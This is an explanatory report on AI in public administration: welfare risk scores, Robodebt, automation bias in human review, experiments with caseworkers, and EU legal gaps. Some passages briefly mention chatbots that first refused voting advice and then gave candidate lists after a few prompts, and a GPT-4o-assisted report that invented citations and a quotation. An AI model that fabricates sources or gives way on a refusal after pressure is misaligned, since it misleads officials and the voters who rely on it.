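Jiahao Chen, a consultant on AI ethics, asks why people hold AI systems to a higher standard than human officials. Amsterdam stopped the model when the city found bias in it, but made no systematic attempt to correct its caseworkers and has repeatedly postponed a promised report on their biases. A model is also easier to test than a caseworker, since a city can run it on thousands of old applications and see whether changing one detail changes the result.

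There are still reasons to be stricter with a model than with a caseworker. A model applies the same error to everyone it scores, whereas one caseworker's prejudice affects only the people whose cases she handles, and a colleague may judge differently. An official can also listen to an explanation. But these reasons are weaker where caseworkers share the same prejudices or follow the same harsh rules, as many did in the childcare scandal.

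There is little evidence from other places. *Applied and Filtered* notes that few researchers have independently evaluated public-sector systems in use, despite cases such as SyRI, a Dutch welfare-fraud system that a court ruled unlawful in 2020. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether its welfare model flagged vulnerable groups too often, and France's social security agency said it had never audited its own model for bias. Without such tests, neither officials nor critics can tell whether a model is better or worse than the people it replaces.

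A fairer comparison would have caseworkers and the model screen the same applications. Investigators would then check every application that either flagged, plus a random sample of the rest, without knowing which had been flagged or by whom. This would show both the cases each missed and the ones each wrongly flagged.

Amnesty International wants governments to stop using opaque models to detect welfare fraud. In May 2026, a Dutch commission urged a halt to data-driven fraud profiling because of the risk of discrimination, NL Times reported. De Zwart suggests that cities instead build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied. Such a model could still overlook some groups, but a person it wrongly picked out would get an unnecessary letter rather than an investigation.

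## Why officials accept wrong outputs

Amsterdam wanted officials to make every final decision in Smart Check, and many governments rely on the same safeguard. In experiments, however, people who received AI advice often couldn't tell when it was wrong. Human review can also add errors when reviewers overturn correct outputs.

### Automation bias, selective adherence and loss of skill

Suppose software recommends refusing a family's claim for rent assistance because their income is too high, but the file includes a letter showing that one parent has just lost her job. An official who sees the letter and refuses the claim anyway shows automation bias. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) calls this an error of commission, in which someone follows incorrect advice. In an error of omission, someone misses a problem that the software did not flag. If the software left out a supplement for a disabled child,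 the official might miss it too.

People may follow wrong advice from an AI system because they miss signs of a mistake or trust the system more than their own judgement, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

Selective adherence means following advice more readily when it fits one's stereotypes. Suppose a risk score wrongly flags 100 migrants and 100 other applicants for investigation. If an official clears only 10 of the migrants but 40 of the others, 90 migrants and 60 others will still be investigated. The official's review would then have created a disparity that was not in the score's mistakes.

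Loss of skill takes longer to appear. An official who only approves recommendations may get worse at assessing claims unaided, and a new recruit may never learn how. The best-known evidence comes from a 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*. Doctors at four Polish clinics found precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies before the clinics introduced AI detection, but in only 22.4% of those they performed without AI afterwards. Other changes at the clinics may have contributed. Comparable figures for welfare officials are lacking, but *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which people who had fluent help from an LLM felt they understood a subject well but learned the least.

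### Why accepting is easier than overriding

An official with eight hours to decide 160 cases has three minutes for each. She might be able to accept a recommendation with one click but have to spend 15 minutes writing a justification to override it. If 5% of the recommendations were wrong, correcting all eight would take two hours and leave her just over two minutes per case. She would also miss her daily target if she fell behind, while nobody might ever notice the errors she let through.

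Officials have a further reason to accept a recommendation, because they can blame the software if it is wrong but would bear sole blame for overriding a correct one.

Human overseers often have many cases to review on a tight schedule, said Ben Green, a researcher on algorithmic fairness at the University of Michigan (Hindi, 2025, in *Green*). People are especially likely to skip independent checks when they have a lot to think about, according to research cited in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026). *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for designing human oversight, gives the example of software that evaluates job interviews, where bad evaluations may go unnoticed when there are many applicants and little time.

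Between 2014 and 2019, Poland used software to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined the help they could get. Clerks could change the result but did so in only 0.58% of cases, according to the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group. It listed lack of time and fear of repercussions from supervisors among the reasons they rarely did. Accurate software needs few corrections, so a low override rate alone doesn't prove automation bias, but it would be surprising if this software had sorted more than 99% of people correctly.

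Faster tools may not give officials more time to check the outputs. *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (2026), a survey of public sector workers in several countries, raises the possibility that higher expectations are absorbing the productivity gains from AI. Frontline workers used generative AI at least as much as their colleagues but knew less about the rules for using it.

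### Tests with Dutch officials and European professionals

Three Dutch experiments, published together in 2023, were an early test of both biases. Participants received a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. Some heard that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert. Automation bias would have led participants to follow the algorithm more often than the expert.

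In two experiments with 605 and 904 members of the public, and a third with 1,345 civil servants, people were no more likely to follow wrong advice when it came from an algorithm. This doesn't mean that they reliably resisted wrong advice.

The second experiment did find selective adherence. People were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert. The civil servants did not show this pattern. They took part soon after the childcare benefits scandal, which the researchers suggested had made them more alert to discrimination. If so, they might become less alert as memories of the scandal fade.

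Dutch police officers behaved similarly in a test of a mock crime-prediction system. *‘Just like I thought’* found that they trusted and followed recommendations that matched their professional intuition. Explaining the recommendations had no effect on trust. Relying on intuition might therefore help an experienced officer reject a faulty recommendation, but it could just as easily lead a prejudiced officer to reject a fair one.

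Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested whether human oversight prevents discrimination in an experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Participants made hiring or lending decisions with advice from either an ordinary AI that discriminated or one designed to be fair. They were equally likely to follow either one, so their oversight did not stop the discrimination. The fair AI reduced gender bias in their decisions but not nationality bias. The EU Policy Lab (2025), a European Commission team, concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it.

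### Caseworkers with a chatbot

These experiments involved predictions and recommendations, whereas *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) studied an LLM chatbot's advice on the rules for food stamps, which help low-income US households buy food. The participants were 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles, who help people apply but do not approve or refuse claims. Each answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions, such as whether a client could deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment.

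A control group had no chatbot. The other participants saw a chatbot suggestion with each question. The researchers had chosen these suggestions in advance to set how often the chatbot was right.

| Chatbot accuracy | Caseworkers | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | 31 | 49% |
| 53–73% | 26 | 57% |
| 80–93% | 17 | 73% |
| 96–100% | 51 | 76% |

Even a mediocre chatbot helped caseworkers on average, but its incorrect suggestions made them much less accurate. On the 35 questions that had both a correct and an incorrect suggestion, caseworkers answered 38% correctly with no suggestion, 73% with a correct one and 18.5% with an incorrect one. Accuracy fell most on easy questions, which at least 75% of the control group answered correctly. An incorrect suggestion cut accuracy on these by about two-thirds.

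The caseworkers also ignored a lot of good advice. On hard questions, those with a chatbot that was always right scored only 65%, although they could have scored 100% by copying its suggestions. Gosciak and colleagues call this an "AI underreliance plateau" because scores stopped keeping pace with the chatbot's accuracy once it reached about 80%.

Caseworkers trusted the chatbot too much or too little because they couldn't judge its advice. Their estimates of its accuracy had almost no correlation with its real accuracy (0.04). They reported following about 70% of its suggestions, with no significant difference between good and bad chatbots. More experienced caseworkers did not do much better. Telling officials to be more sceptical could therefore make them reject correct advice along with the mistakes.

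The participants had no access to manuals or search engines, and only about half the questions resembled their daily work. They might have caught more mistakes with time to look up the rules. The suggestions were also unusually clear because experts had selected them. When the researchers tested a real chatbot built for such caseworkers, it answered 85% of multiple-choice questions correctly but only 76% of open-ended ones.

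*Assessing Generative AI Value in a Public Sector Context* (Fitzpatrick, Kelly and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with staff at the Central Bank of Ireland. Generative AI improved the quality of their work by 17% and made them 34% faster on a task that involved understanding documents, but on a data analysis task it lowered quality by 12% and saved no significant time. An official who had learned to trust the AI with documents would therefore have been wrong to trust it as much with data analysis.

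### When review removes more errors than it adds

Suppose an AI system recommends decisions on 10,000 claims and gets 5% of them wrong. Officials review every recommendation and catch 30% of the errors, but they also wrongly overturn 2% of the correct recommendations.

| | Without review | With review |
|---|---|---|
| AI errors that remain | 500 | 350 |
| Correct outputs wrongly overturned | 0 | 190 |
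| Total errors | 500 | 540 |

The officials correct 150 errors but introduce 190 new ones. They seem careful because they leave 98% of the correct outputs alone, but there are 19 times as many correct outputs as wrong ones, so changing the other 2% creates more errors than the officials fix.

More generally, let e be the AI's error rate, c the share of its errors that reviewers catch, and f the share of correct outputs that they wrongly overturn. For decisions with two possible answers, the error rate after review is:

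Errors after review = e(1 − c) + f(1 − e)

Review reduces the number of errors only if:

c × e > f × (1 − e)

If an AI system is wrong 5% of the time, human review reduces the total number of errors only if reviewers are more than 19 times as likely to overturn a wrong output as a correct one. This threshold rises as the AI becomes more accurate.

| AI error rate | Share of errors reviewers must catch, if f is 2% |
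|---|---|
| 20% | More than 8% |
| 10% | More than 18% |
| 5% | More than 38% |
| 1% | Impossible (198%) |

Reviewers may also catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rare. In a simulated baggage search published in 2005, people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. An official who has approved many correct recommendations in a row may look less closely at the next one.

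On the 35 questions described above, the caseworkers were far from meeting the condition. They answered correctly after 18.5% of the chatbot's incorrect suggestions and incorrectly after 27% of its correct ones. At those rates, their review would reduce errors only if the chatbot was wrong on more than 59% of the questions.

But some errors do more harm than others. Suppose all 500 AI errors are wrongful refusals of rent assistance, and all 190 new errors are payments to people who don't qualify. If the city considers a wrongful refusal twice as harmful as a wrongful payment, the harm falls from 1,000 units to 890 (350 × 2 + 190), even though the number of errors rises. The same review would look much worse if the AI mostly approved too many claims and officials wrongly refused people who qualified.

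### Robodebt and the limits of checking cases

Checking individual cases helps little when the software follows a wrong rule. From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government used an automated scheme, later called Robodebt, to claim back welfare payments. It compared the income people had reported each fortnight with the annual income in their tax records. If the two didn't match and the person didn't provide evidence to explain why, the system spread the annual income evenly over the fortnights and calculated a debt.

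Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 in half a year of work, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights. Her benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$300 a fortnight. While claiming she earns nothing, so she correctly receives the full amount. Averaging gives her an income of A$1,000 in every fortnight of the year:

False debt = 13 × (1,000 − 300) × 0.5 = A$4,550

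The arithmetic is correct, but the debt it produces does not exist, because the method works only for people with a steady income. Many people claim benefits precisely because their income is unsteady.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in July 2023, called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The commission heard from the families of young men who had taken their own lives after receiving debt notices.

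Most of the failures it described were in policy. Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that using averages in this way would require a change in the law. The proposal that went to cabinet promised large savings but left this out. The government also shifted the burden of proof onto recipients, who had to find payslips that were often years old. Before Robodebt, staff checked discrepancies and could ask employers for records. Dropping most of this work let the government increase its checks from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week.

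Some faults were in the software and its design. When an employer's name appeared differently in two databases, the system could count the same job twice. Some letters went to old addresses, and early ones left out the phone number of the team that handled the debts. Better software could have fixed these problems, but the system would still have issued unlawful debts.

The scheme had removed most officials from the process, so this was not mainly a case of officials deferring to a computer. An official who checked each calculation against the rule would still have approved the false debts. Some frontline staff recognised the problem and warned their managers, but the scheme continued. In 2017, a tribunal member ruled against averaging in several cases. The department continued to use the method and did not appeal, which kept the rulings out of public view.

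The government stopped relying solely on averaging in November 2019, shortly before it conceded in court that one debt calculated that way was invalid. In 2020 it promised to refund about A$721 million. In September 2025 it agreed to pay victims a further A$475 million in compensation.

### AI in elected offices and government reports

In 2023 Ramiro Rosário, a city councillor in Porto Alegre, Brazil, asked ChatGPT to draft an ordinance that would stop the city from charging residents for replacing stolen water meters. All 36 council members voted for it, and the others did not know that ChatGPT had drafted it. Rosário revealed this after the ordinance took effect that November, and the ordinance remained in force. He said the council might not even have voted on it if he had told them earlier.

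Councillors often vote on drafts that staff or lobbyists wrote, so ChatGPT's role does not in itself make the ordinance a bad law. The ordinance was short and dealt with a problem any councillor could understand. The risk would be greater with a long bill, where a plausible clause could have effects that neither its sponsor nor the other members had considered.

Errors are harder to find when officials don't disclose that they used AI. The Joint Research Centre (2026), the European Commission's science service, interviewed 31 people in eight public administrations and found that civil servants often try commercial AI tools outside official channels. A supervisor who doesn't know that a chatbot wrote a briefing may not think to check whether its sources exist.

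Officials can also accept wrong outputs in expert reports they have paid for. Australia's employment department paid the consultancy Deloitte about A$440,000 to review an IT system that automates penalties for jobseekers. After the report came out in 2025, Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited works that did not exist. The report also included an invented quotation from the court case about Robodebt debts. A corrected version replaced it that October, omitting 14 of the 141 references and adding a disclosure that Deloitte had used GPT-4o. Deloitte repaid the last instalment of its fee. The department said the report's findings and recommendations still stood, but the errors gave readers good reason to check the rest of it.

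It can be impossible to tell from a policy whether AI helped to make it. Marsh (2026), in *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government’s Decisions?*, considers many of the figures in the US tariffs of April 2025 bizarre and often nonsensical. Some people noticed that chatbots suggested a similar formula when asked, but that does not prove officials used a chatbot. AlgorithmWatch's *Chatbots & Democratic Decisionmakers* offers guidelines for politicians and officials who use chatbots for research, policy arguments or drafting laws.

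In September 2025, Albanian Prime Minister Edi Rama gave an AI system called Diella the title of minister. He promised that it would gradually take over decisions on public contracts and make them free of corruption. Albania's National Agency for Information Society had created Diella as a chatbot with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI (Pérez, 2026, *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción*).

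A year later, the agency was under investigation for allegedly rigging tenders, as ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026) reported. Corrupt people who run the system or write a tender's conditions can rig the tender without bribing the AI minister. Rama was still promoting Diella on 25 September 2026, when he told the United Nations General Assembly that he had created it to make public services more accessible and the state more accountable, according to Zëri's *Rama* (2026).

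In *Albania's AI Turn*, Hasanaliaj (2026) asks who is in charge when algorithms shape decisions. The presidential decree on Prime Minister Rama's government formally made him responsible for creating and running Diella. But a company that loses a contract also needs the reasons for the decision and someone with the authority to change it.

### Which remedies help

One remedy is to have officials decide before they see the AI's recommendation. *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that this reduces over-reliance. Suppose an official gets 90% of the 10,000 claims right by herself, the AI gets 95% right, and their errors are independent. Both will be wrong on only 50 claims (10,000 × 0.10 × 0.05). They will disagree on 1,400, which go to a second official. If the second official gets 90% of those right, 140 errors will remain, for a total of 190, compared with 500 if the AI decided alone.

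This takes 11,400 human decisions, so it saves no staff time and is best for decisions that can do serious harm, such as accusing someone of fraud. It also catches fewer errors if people and the AI tend to get the same cases wrong. In the worst case, the first official would be wrong about every claim that the AI got wrong, and none of the 500 errors would be caught. A second official settles the disagreements because the first might stick with her original answer, as the Dutch police officers tended to do.

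Showing how uncertain the AI is could save time by directing officials to the claims most likely to be wrong. Suppose the AI marks 1,000 of the 10,000 claims as uncertain, and these include 400 of its 500 errors. If officials review only these claims, and again correct 30% of the errors and wrongly change 2% of the correct outputs, they would remove 120 errors and add 12. The total would fall from 500 to 392, whereas reviewing every claim raised it to 540. Officials could also spend ten times as long on each claim without increasing the total review time.

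But this works only if the AI's estimates are informative, and those from the British transport department's consultation tool were not. Gosciak and colleagues also warn that confidence scores may not improve accuracy when people and LLMs make similar mistakes.

Explanations are a weaker remedy for over-reliance than they seem. *Trusting the Tool* notes that they can increase it, and that they help mainly when checking the answer is easier than working it out. When a tool concludes that a family doesn't qualify, a persuasive paragraph doesn't make that conclusion easier to check, but a link to the exact rule and payslip may. Gosciak and colleagues recommend quoting policy documents word for word, although they have not yet reported whether this improves accuracy.

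Planting errors can test whether review works. Airport security managers already insert fake images of weapons into X-ray scans to test their staff. A city could mix 100 claims with known wrong recommendations into officials' work, then remove them before any decision took effect. If the officials caught 30, their true detection rate would probably be between 21% and 39%. The city would also need to include recommendations known to be correct, to measure how often officials wrongly overturn them. It could then use the formula to decide whether review was worthwhile. Seeing errors more often might also keep officials alert, but they could start looking for the planted ones and pay less attention to ordinary mistakes.

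More time per case should help if officials use it to check evidence, but none of the experiments above varied how long people had, so they can't show how much time is enough. A city could find out by giving randomly chosen officials three, six or twelve minutes for the same set of planted errors.

Making a named official answerable for each decision may also encourage checking. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that automation bias appears to vary with accountability. In an older flight simulator experiment, students made fewer automation errors when they had to account for their overall performance or accuracy. But an official who must justify only her overrides will have even more reason to accept every output. A better rule would require her to explain a random sample of both her overrides and her acceptances, and would give her the time and authority to disagree.

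### Green's case against oversight rules

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Green examined 41 policies and found that people are generally unable to provide the oversight these policies require. He also found that, because the policies assume this oversight works, they make it easier for governments to adopt flawed or controversial algorithms without fixing them.

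A city may win approval for a welfare risk score that discriminates by promising that an official will check every case. When the score later harms people, the agency and the software company can blame the official for not stopping it, even though others chose the system and she may have had three minutes per case and no way to see how the score worked.

Green proposes putting the burden on institutions instead. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and provide evidence that any planned human oversight works. The public could then review and approve the plan. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) raises a similar concern about the US, where human review is quickly becoming policymakers' default safeguard. Laws requiring human oversight in other countries face the same problem if nobody tests whether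 reviewers can provide it.

Human oversight sometimes works. The Parliament Magazine mentions child welfare experts in the United Kingdom who corrected bad advice from an algorithm. But the same article describes an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked. The article recommends mandatory tests of human oversight, and Green also wants evidence before an agency relies on reviewers.

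Another reply is that even poor reviewers give people someone to appeal to. A reviewer hearing an appeal is better placed to catch a mistake than one who approves recommendations all day, because the applicant can point it out and provide new evidence. A city could therefore drop routine review of low-risk cases and spend the time on appeals. Appeals would help only people who knew about the decision and felt able to challenge it, so the city would still need to check a random sample of the decisions nobody appealed.

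Institutions can fail as badly as individual reviewers. Robodebt passed through government departments and cabinet even though government lawyers had identified the legal problem before the scheme started. Green's requirement for public approval might have stopped it, but only if the department had been forced to publish the lawyers' advice.

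## What the law requires and where it leaves gaps

European Union (EU) law will require public bodies to assess, supervise and explain AI systems that help decide who gets benefits, but most of these duties do not start until December 2027. Data protection law already limits decisions that software makes alone. Neither set of rules clearly covers a general chatbot that tells people how to vote.

Three EU laws matter most. The AI Act of 2024 bans a few uses of AI and sets detailed duties for a list of "high-risk" uses. Some duties fall on the provider, which develops an AI system or sells it under its own name, and others on the deployer, which uses it. If a city buys risk-scoring software for rent assistance, the software company is the provider and the city is the deployer. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives rights to people whose personal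 data an organisation uses. The Digital Services Act (DSA) covers online platforms and search engines, and places extra duties on those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

### Which duties apply in December 2026

The AI Act's duties for high-risk AI systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. A few days earlier, the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that include public benefits and elections. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) cites late technical standards and the slow creation of national regulators as reasons. By October, European standards bodies had published only one of the standards, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's regularly updated timeline, *AI Act* (2025).

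| Duty | Who owes it to whom | Highest fine for a company | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify the risk (AI Act) | Provider, to regulators | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | Not yet |
| Assess effects on rights (AI Act) | Mainly public bodies, to regulators | Each country decides | Not yet |
| Assess effects on data protection (GDPR) | Organisations planning risky uses of personal data, to the people concerned | €10 million or 2% | Applies |
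| Keep a human able to intervene (AI Act) | Provider and deployer, to the people affected | €15 million or 3% | Not yet |
| Offer human review and appeal of fully automated decisions (GDPR) | Organisation that decides, to the person | €20 million or 4% | Applies |
| Explain a decision (AI Act) | Deployer, to the person | Each country decides | Formally applies, with doubtful effect |
| Submit to an independent audit (DSA) | Very large platforms, to the European Commission | 6% | Applies |

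Where the table gives two figures, the higher one is the limit. Countries can exempt their own public bodies from fines under the AI Act and the GDPR, so a city that breaks the rules may face only an order to stop.

Systems already in use will have longer to comply. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the amended articles, which give public authorities until 2 August 2030 for older systems, unless the design changes significantly before then. A city that started using a risk score in November 2027 could run it for more than two and a half years without meeting the high-risk duties. A newspaper's AI voting adviser introduced the same month would have no deadline until its design changed significantly.

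Parts of the AI Act already apply. Since February 2025 it has banned "social scoring", which could include a welfare score that penalises people for behaviour unrelated to their claim. Since August 2026, providers have had to make sure their chatbots tell people they are talking to an AI system.

### Classifying the risk

Providers classify their own AI systems as high-risk or not. The high-risk list includes AI that public authorities use to judge whether people qualify for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, withdraw or reclaim those benefits. A provider can avoid the label if the system does only a minor task, such as preparing files, but not if it profiles people by using their personal data to evaluate them. A system that scores individual claimants profiles them in this way, so it remains high-risk.

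Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a city's AI system can be high-risk even if officials make the final decision, because adding a person does not change what the system is for. A function also does not count as merely preparatory if it materially influences how officials examine a benefit application. A score that only selects claims for investigation would therefore probably be high-risk, although the guidelines are not final and only courts can give binding interpretations of the law.

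Simple software can fall outside the Act entirely. The Act defines an AI system as one that infers how to produce its outputs, so the Commission's draft excludes voting questionnaires with fixed scoring. The income averaging behind Robodebt was also a fixed rule, so a European version would probably not count as AI, even if it produced many false debts.

For elections, a system is high-risk if it is meant to influence the result or how people vote, and if people are directly exposed to its output. The draft applies this test to many of the uses described in earlier sections.

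| Use | High-risk under the draft? |
|---|---|
| Chatbot that a party builds to win votes | Yes |
| AI that targets political advertisements | Yes |
| AI voting advice application | Yes |
| Voting questionnaire with fixed scoring | No, because it is not an AI system |
| General social media feed that includes politics | No, because influence is not its purpose |
| AI that drafts campaign messages for staff to review and send | No |
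| AI that models voters for academic research | No |

A party's chatbot is high-risk when it tries to persuade a voter, but an AI system that writes the same argument for a volunteer to send is not. In *Intentionality Unlocked* (2026), the European Partnership for Democracy, a network of organisations that support democracy, objects to a similar gap. It wants the high-risk category to include software that analyses voters when the results feed directly into targeted messages, and to explicitly cover recommender systems tuned to promote or suppress election content.

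AI tools that summarise consultation responses are not on the high-risk list, even though they can determine which arguments a minister sees. It is also unclear whether a participatory budgeting vote counts as a local referendum, so an AI delegate that voted in one might not be high-risk either.

### Whether a chatbot's voting advice counts

A general chatbot's status under the AI Act depends more on the purpose its provider states than on the answers it gives. The Act defines a system's intended purpose by what the provider says in its instructions, advertising and technical documents, according to the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A company that never offers its chatbot as a voting adviser can therefore argue that people who ask it how to vote are using it outside its intended purpose.

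The Commission's draft complicates this defence. It excludes general chatbots from the category if they have "sufficient safeguards", such as refusing to give voting advice or providing only neutral facts about elections. EPD takes this to mean that a chatbot without them can count as a voting advice tool, and asks the Commission to say so clearly.

But excluding chatbots with safeguards from the category does not establish that all chatbots without them belong in it. The same paragraph of the draft requires a system to be directed towards influencing elections, not merely capable of it.

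| Chatbot | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Its provider advertises it for voting advice | High-risk |
| It consistently refuses to give voting advice | Not high-risk |
| It recommends parties freely, but its provider never advertises this | Probably not high-risk under the Act's wording, but high-risk on EPD's reading |
| It refuses at first, then gives in | Depends on what "sufficient" means |

The chatbots that recommended parties in the Dutch tests would fall into one of the last two rows. So would the chatbots that gave reporters lists of candidates after two or three prompts, if they did the same in Europe.

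The companies have the better argument on the wording of the Act. Lawmakers can write a test that does not depend on intention, as they did in 2026 when they banned AI systems that produce sexual images of people without their consent. That ban also covers systems that lack adequate safeguards and would foreseeably produce such images. The election category has no similar clause. The Commission has the power to amend the high-risk list, and doing so would provide a firmer basis than a sentence in its guidelines.

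Currently, a carefully designed AI voting adviser would have to meet the high-risk duties, while a general chatbot giving worse advice to far more people might not. The system suggested earlier, which combines a chatbot with a published formula, would also be high-risk.

Even if the category covered a general chatbot, enforcement could come too late for an election. Only the Commission's AI Office supervises systems, such as ChatGPT and Gemini, whose provider also developed the underlying model. A national regulator can ask the office to investigate, but the office has up to four months to say whether it will. A regulator that asked at the start of a six-week campaign might not get an answer until after the vote.

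### Assessing effects beforehand

From December 2027, a public body must assess how a high-risk system could affect people's rights before it first uses the system. It must describe how it will use the system, which groups may be affected, what harm they could suffer, who will oversee the system and what will happen if something goes wrong. It sends the results to the regulator and puts a summary in an EU database.

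The regulator does not have to approve the assessment, and the law does not require the body to consult the people affected or run a trial. An assessment done without a trial could have missed the biases that Amsterdam found by testing Smart Check.

This duty also leaves out most of the organisations likely to use AI in elections. It applies mainly to public bodies and private companies that provide public services, so it would not normally cover a party with a persuasive chatbot or a newspaper with an AI voting adviser.

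The GDPR already requires an assessment for risky uses of personal data, and the 2026 changes let public bodies reuse relevant parts of it. This avoids duplicate work, but assessing whether a city stores nationality data securely does not show whether the city's score treats immigrants fairly.

Another 2026 change may help more with bias. Organisations can now use sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, to detect and correct bias in a wider range of AI systems, if other data would not be enough and they delete the sensitive data afterwards. The European Parliament and Council cited risk scores for public permits as an example. However, the rule allows such testing but does not require it.

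The DSA requires very large platforms and search engines to assess, at least once a year, how their services may harm civic discourse and elections, and to reduce the risks they find. These duties cover X's ranking algorithm and Google's AI search summaries. But the law does not define how much extra anger or hostility counts as a serious risk, and the platforms make the first judgement themselves. They could reasonably cite the small effects in the feed experiments to argue that the risk is not serious.

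### Keeping a human able to intervene

Under the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must design it so that a person can understand its limits, override its output and stop it. The deployer must choose overseers with the necessary training and authority. The Act mentions automation bias as something these overseers should be aware of. But it sets no minimum time for reviewing each case and does not require anyone to measure how many errors the overseers catch. The experiments with officials suggest that they may catch few.

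The GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly agreed to it, or a law permits it with suitable safeguards. A government can therefore automate benefit decisions by passing a law that includes such safeguards.

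Organisations can also avoid the GDPR's limit on solely automated decisions by having a person make the decision. European data protection regulators say the person's involvement must be meaningful, so routinely approving whatever the software recommends is not enough. Under the AI Act, adding a reviewer does not stop a system from being high-risk, so the Act's duties for high-risk systems still apply.

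In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made the GDPR's limit on automated decisions harder to avoid. A bank had refused a loan to a German woman after the credit agency SCHUFA gave her a low score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and the bank made the decision. The court ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise neither company would have owed her the protections for automated decisions, because the bank had not calculated the score and SCHUFA had not refused the loan.

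The same reasoning could apply to a city that buys risk scores from a company. If officials refuse nearly everyone with a high score, the score may count as the decision, even if an official signs every letter. The court did not say what percentage of decisions would have to follow the score. Polish clerks almost never changed how software sorted unemployed people, which looks like strong reliance by almost any definition.

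It is less clear whether the limit covers a score that only triggers an investigation. The city could argue that an investigation is not a refusal. A claimant could answer that a home visit and a demand for bank records affect her significantly, whatever the officials conclude.

### Explaining a decision

A Dutch court considered a similar question in 2020, in a case about the welfare-fraud system SyRI. The government combined data such as work, tax, property and benefit records to identify people who might be committing fraud. It refused to reveal the risk model or the indicators, partly because fraudsters might adapt.

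The District Court of The Hague found that a SyRI flag significantly affected a person's private life, even though it had no direct legal consequence. It ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to respect for private life in the European Convention on Human Rights, because nobody outside the government could check how the system worked or whether it discriminated. The government stopped using SyRI and did not appeal.

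The judgment did not ban risk scores. The court accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim, and Amsterdam went on developing Smart Check. Listing Smart Check in a public register and making its model open to inspection met some of the court's objections but did not make the results fair.

For fully automated decisions, the GDPR also entitles people to meaningful information about the logic involved. An Austrian woman failed an automated credit check for a mobile phone contract costing about €10 a month. In February 2025, the Court of Justice ruled that she was entitled to an explanation, in terms she could understand, of how the company had used her data. A complicated formula would not be enough, but the company could explain how different data would have changed the result. A rent-assistance applicant might learn, for instance, that her score would have been below the threshold if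 she had moved home once instead of four times.

The AI Act extends the right to an explanation to decisions people make with the help of a high-risk system. The applicant could ask the city to explain the score's role and the main reasons for the decision. This right is not in the postponed part of the Act, so it has formally applied since August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems do not apply until December 2027. A city could argue that the right has no effect until then, and that older systems are exempt for even longer.

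### Appeals and compensation

Under the GDPR, people subject to a permitted automated decision can usually ask for human review, give their side and contest the result. National law normally lets people appeal a benefit decision whether or not an agency used AI. The AI Act adds a right to complain to a regulator, which can use the complaint in its supervision but does not have to decide the person's case.

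Appeals help only when someone has made a decision about a particular person. A voter who misses a deadline because a chatbot gave the wrong date has no decision to appeal, and neither does a resident whose comment an AI summary left out.

The law also leaves gaps in compensation. People can claim damages for a breach of the GDPR, but they must show that the breach harmed them. In 2025 the European Commission withdrew a proposal that would have made it easier to sue over harm caused by AI. New EU product liability rules cover software sold after 9 December 2026, but only for injury, damage to property and loss of data. A family that lost its rent assistance because of a faulty score could not use these rules to recover the money.

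### Audits and enforcement

The AI Act does not require independent checks before most high-risk systems go on sale. Providers assess their own systems for use in benefits and elections, and the Act currently requires outside assessors only for some biometric systems and regulated products. Regulators can investigate later, and the AI Office can fine a company up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day it ignores an order.

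The DSA is stricter, requiring very large platforms to pay for an independent audit every year and give approved researchers access to data. The Commission issued its first penalty under the law in December 2025, fining X €120 million for misleading users with its paid blue check marks, keeping an inadequate register of advertisements and obstructing researchers' access to data.

None of these findings concerned the effect of X's ranking on elections, although X's failure to give researchers data makes that effect harder to study. It is easier to prove that a register is incomplete than that an algorithm damaged civic discourse. The Commission had opened a case against TikTok over election risks after Romania annulled the first round of its presidential election. When it fined X a year later, it had not yet decided that case.

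### Whether agencies complete registers and assessments

A public algorithm register lists the systems that government bodies use and what they are for, so that journalists, researchers and residents can ask questions about them. It works only if agencies fill it in. The Netherlands Court of Audit asked 70 government organisations about their AI in 2024 and found 433 systems, only 5% of which were in the national register. The organisations had not assessed the risks of more than half of the systems.

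Britain made its register compulsory for central government departments in 2024, but a parliamentary committee found that it had only 33 entries by January 2025. Both registers were fairly new, and coverage may have improved since. Even so, the figures show that agencies do not always publish promptly when told to.

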